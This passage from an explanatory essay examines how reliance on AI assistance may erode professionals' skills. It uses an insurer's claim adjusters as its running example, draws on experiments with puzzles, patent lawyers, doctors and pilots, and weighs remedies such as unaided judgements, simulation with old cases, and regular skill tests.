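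Everyone then solved puzzles alone. Accuracy was about the same in all three groups, but people who had been given easy access to AI help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI. The easy-access group also gained less in correct placements per minute, although the evidence for that difference was weak. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help tended to gain more skill, but how often they asked was not related to their gains. An adjuster who thinks about a claim before consulting the AI may therefore keep learning even if she consults it every time.

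The researchers also found that people's results with AI overstated how well they could later solve the puzzles alone. An insurer that judges its adjusters only by their AI-assisted decisions could likewise overestimate how well they would decide without AI.

### From a short experiment to a career

Short experiments can show that AI help replaces practice, because random assignment rules out most other explanations, but not whether the effect accumulates over years, levels off or disappears after a week of working alone. Participants are also new to both the task and the tool, while professionals have habits and colleagues, and their decisions have consequences. A six-point loss in an experiment therefore can't be multiplied by the number of working days in a career to estimate the long-term effect.

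Riva and colleagues note that most of the evidence covers minutes to weeks, but describe some longer studies. In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. On a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no average gain. The juniors hadn't become worse, but they had apparently learned little from three months of producing better drafts with AI. However, customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant kept some of their productivity gains when the system went down, so people can also learn from an AI's suggestions.

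The longer-term evidence comes from older technology. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time they lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade. Margondai and colleagues cite aviation research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to follow the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues, in a published reply to their critics, cite another study in which pilots' manual skills also declined. Reviewers need diagnosis and judgement most, so the aviation findings are a reason for concern even if reviewers can still do the routine work.

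### How much practice does each arrangement leave?

Guided review preserves the most practice, provided the adjuster assesses the claims herself. If she has time to check 75 of her 200 daily files and signs the rest unread, she gets practice on only those 75. Even in those files, the AI has already found the mismatched dates, so she may get better at judging its flags but worse at noticing what it missed.

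Full automation removes nearly all of the staff's practice at assessing claims. If the insurer audits one claim in 100, its staff assess only those claims and the ones that customers appeal. After a few years, the insurer may have nobody who can audit the AI well or take over when it fails.

Selective automation has a mixed effect on reviewers' skill. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the AI decided the 7,000 safest and adjusters reviewed the other 3,000. The AI was wrong on one in 15 of those 3,000, compared with one in 43 overall, so the adjusters saw its errors more often and had more chances to learn to recognize them. But they no longer had ordinary claims for comparison, and their work became harder because every file was difficult.

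The cost calculation behind selective automation can make the loss of skill worse. If lack of practice lowered the adjusters' catch rate from 60% to 45%, the threshold for review in the insurance example would rise from 3.3% to 4.4%. The 2,500 claims with a 4% chance of error would then go to the AI, leaving the adjusters with 500. With so few claims to practise on, their catch rate might fall again. Each step would look sensible on the insurer's figures because the calculation leaves out the value of practice.

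### How can an organisation keep the skill?

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. The available remedies are plausible, but researchers have tested few of them on professionals over long periods.

Asking adjusters to judge a claim before they see the AI's answer makes them practise on real work. This form of cognitive forcing has a mixed record of catching errors, but it could preserve skill even where it doesn't improve today's decisions. The puzzle experiment offers some support, since people who worked longer on their own improved more. The insurer could require this for only one file in ten, chosen at random. An adjuster who handles 200 files a day would then make 20 unaided judgements, which would take two hours at six minutes each.

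In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) go further and recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. Yet the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If the AI caused their decline, regular work without it didn't prevent that decline. Switching off a useful AI can also harm the patients examined that day. Simulation avoids this risk, and insurers can do it cheaply with old claims whose outcomes they know.

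An insurer that uses selective automation could use its random audits to keep adjusters in practice. Adjusters could decide the audited claims without seeing the AI's answers, and the insurer could then compare the two. The adjusters would see ordinary claims again, and the insurer would learn about both the AI's errors and its staff's skill.

Juniors need more protection than experienced staff because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* points out that routine coding and bug fixes, the tasks that traditionally trained new developers, are also the easiest to automate. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, 12 of 13 accounts described the AI answering basic questions that used to go to senior colleagues. This saves the seniors time but gives them fewer chances to notice what a junior hasn't understood.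 Some of the juniors had made their own rules, such as never using a function without understanding why it was there.

An employer could make such rules part of training. For example, a new adjuster might decide simple claims alone for her first months, then get hints from the AI and only later its recommendations. Riva and colleagues describe a school experiment that supports giving hints. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than other students in practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of this harm. This training is slower and more expensive than letting juniors approve the AI's work, and an employer may be reluctant to pay to train people whom a competitor could hire away.

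Regular unaided tests would show whether any of this works. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) recommends measuring clinicians' performance with and without AI. Results from everyday work vary too much to reveal a change in one person. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would require about 820 unaided colonoscopies by one doctor before the AI arrived and another 820 afterwards. A test that uses old cases with known answers needs far fewer, because everyone can judge the same cases. The first test should take place before the AI arrives, or the organisation will have nothing to compare later results with. People who know they are being tested will try harder, so a good score shows that they still have the skill but not that they use it every day.

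### When is it acceptable to lose a skill?

People have given up many skills to machines without much harm. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who no longer search every frame for growths may turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if the organisation doesn't preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

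An insurer can apply this test to each skill separately. Adjusters can safely forget how to add up a long invoice, because software does it reliably and anyone can check the total. But they still need to be able to recognise an unreasonable repair bill if the insurer relies on them to catch the AI's mistakes on those bills. If the AI decides repair claims on its own, fewer people need that skill, but auditors and the staff who hear appeals still do.

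How many people need to keep the skill depends partly on how quickly it would be needed. A doctor whose AI fails halfway through a colonoscopy has to continue without it, but an insurer can hold claims for a day or two while it finds help. A small team that regularly decides claims without AI may therefore be enough for the insurer, which can let most of its adjusters specialise in something else. The team must still be large enough to cope with an outage, and it needs new members before the experienced ones retire.
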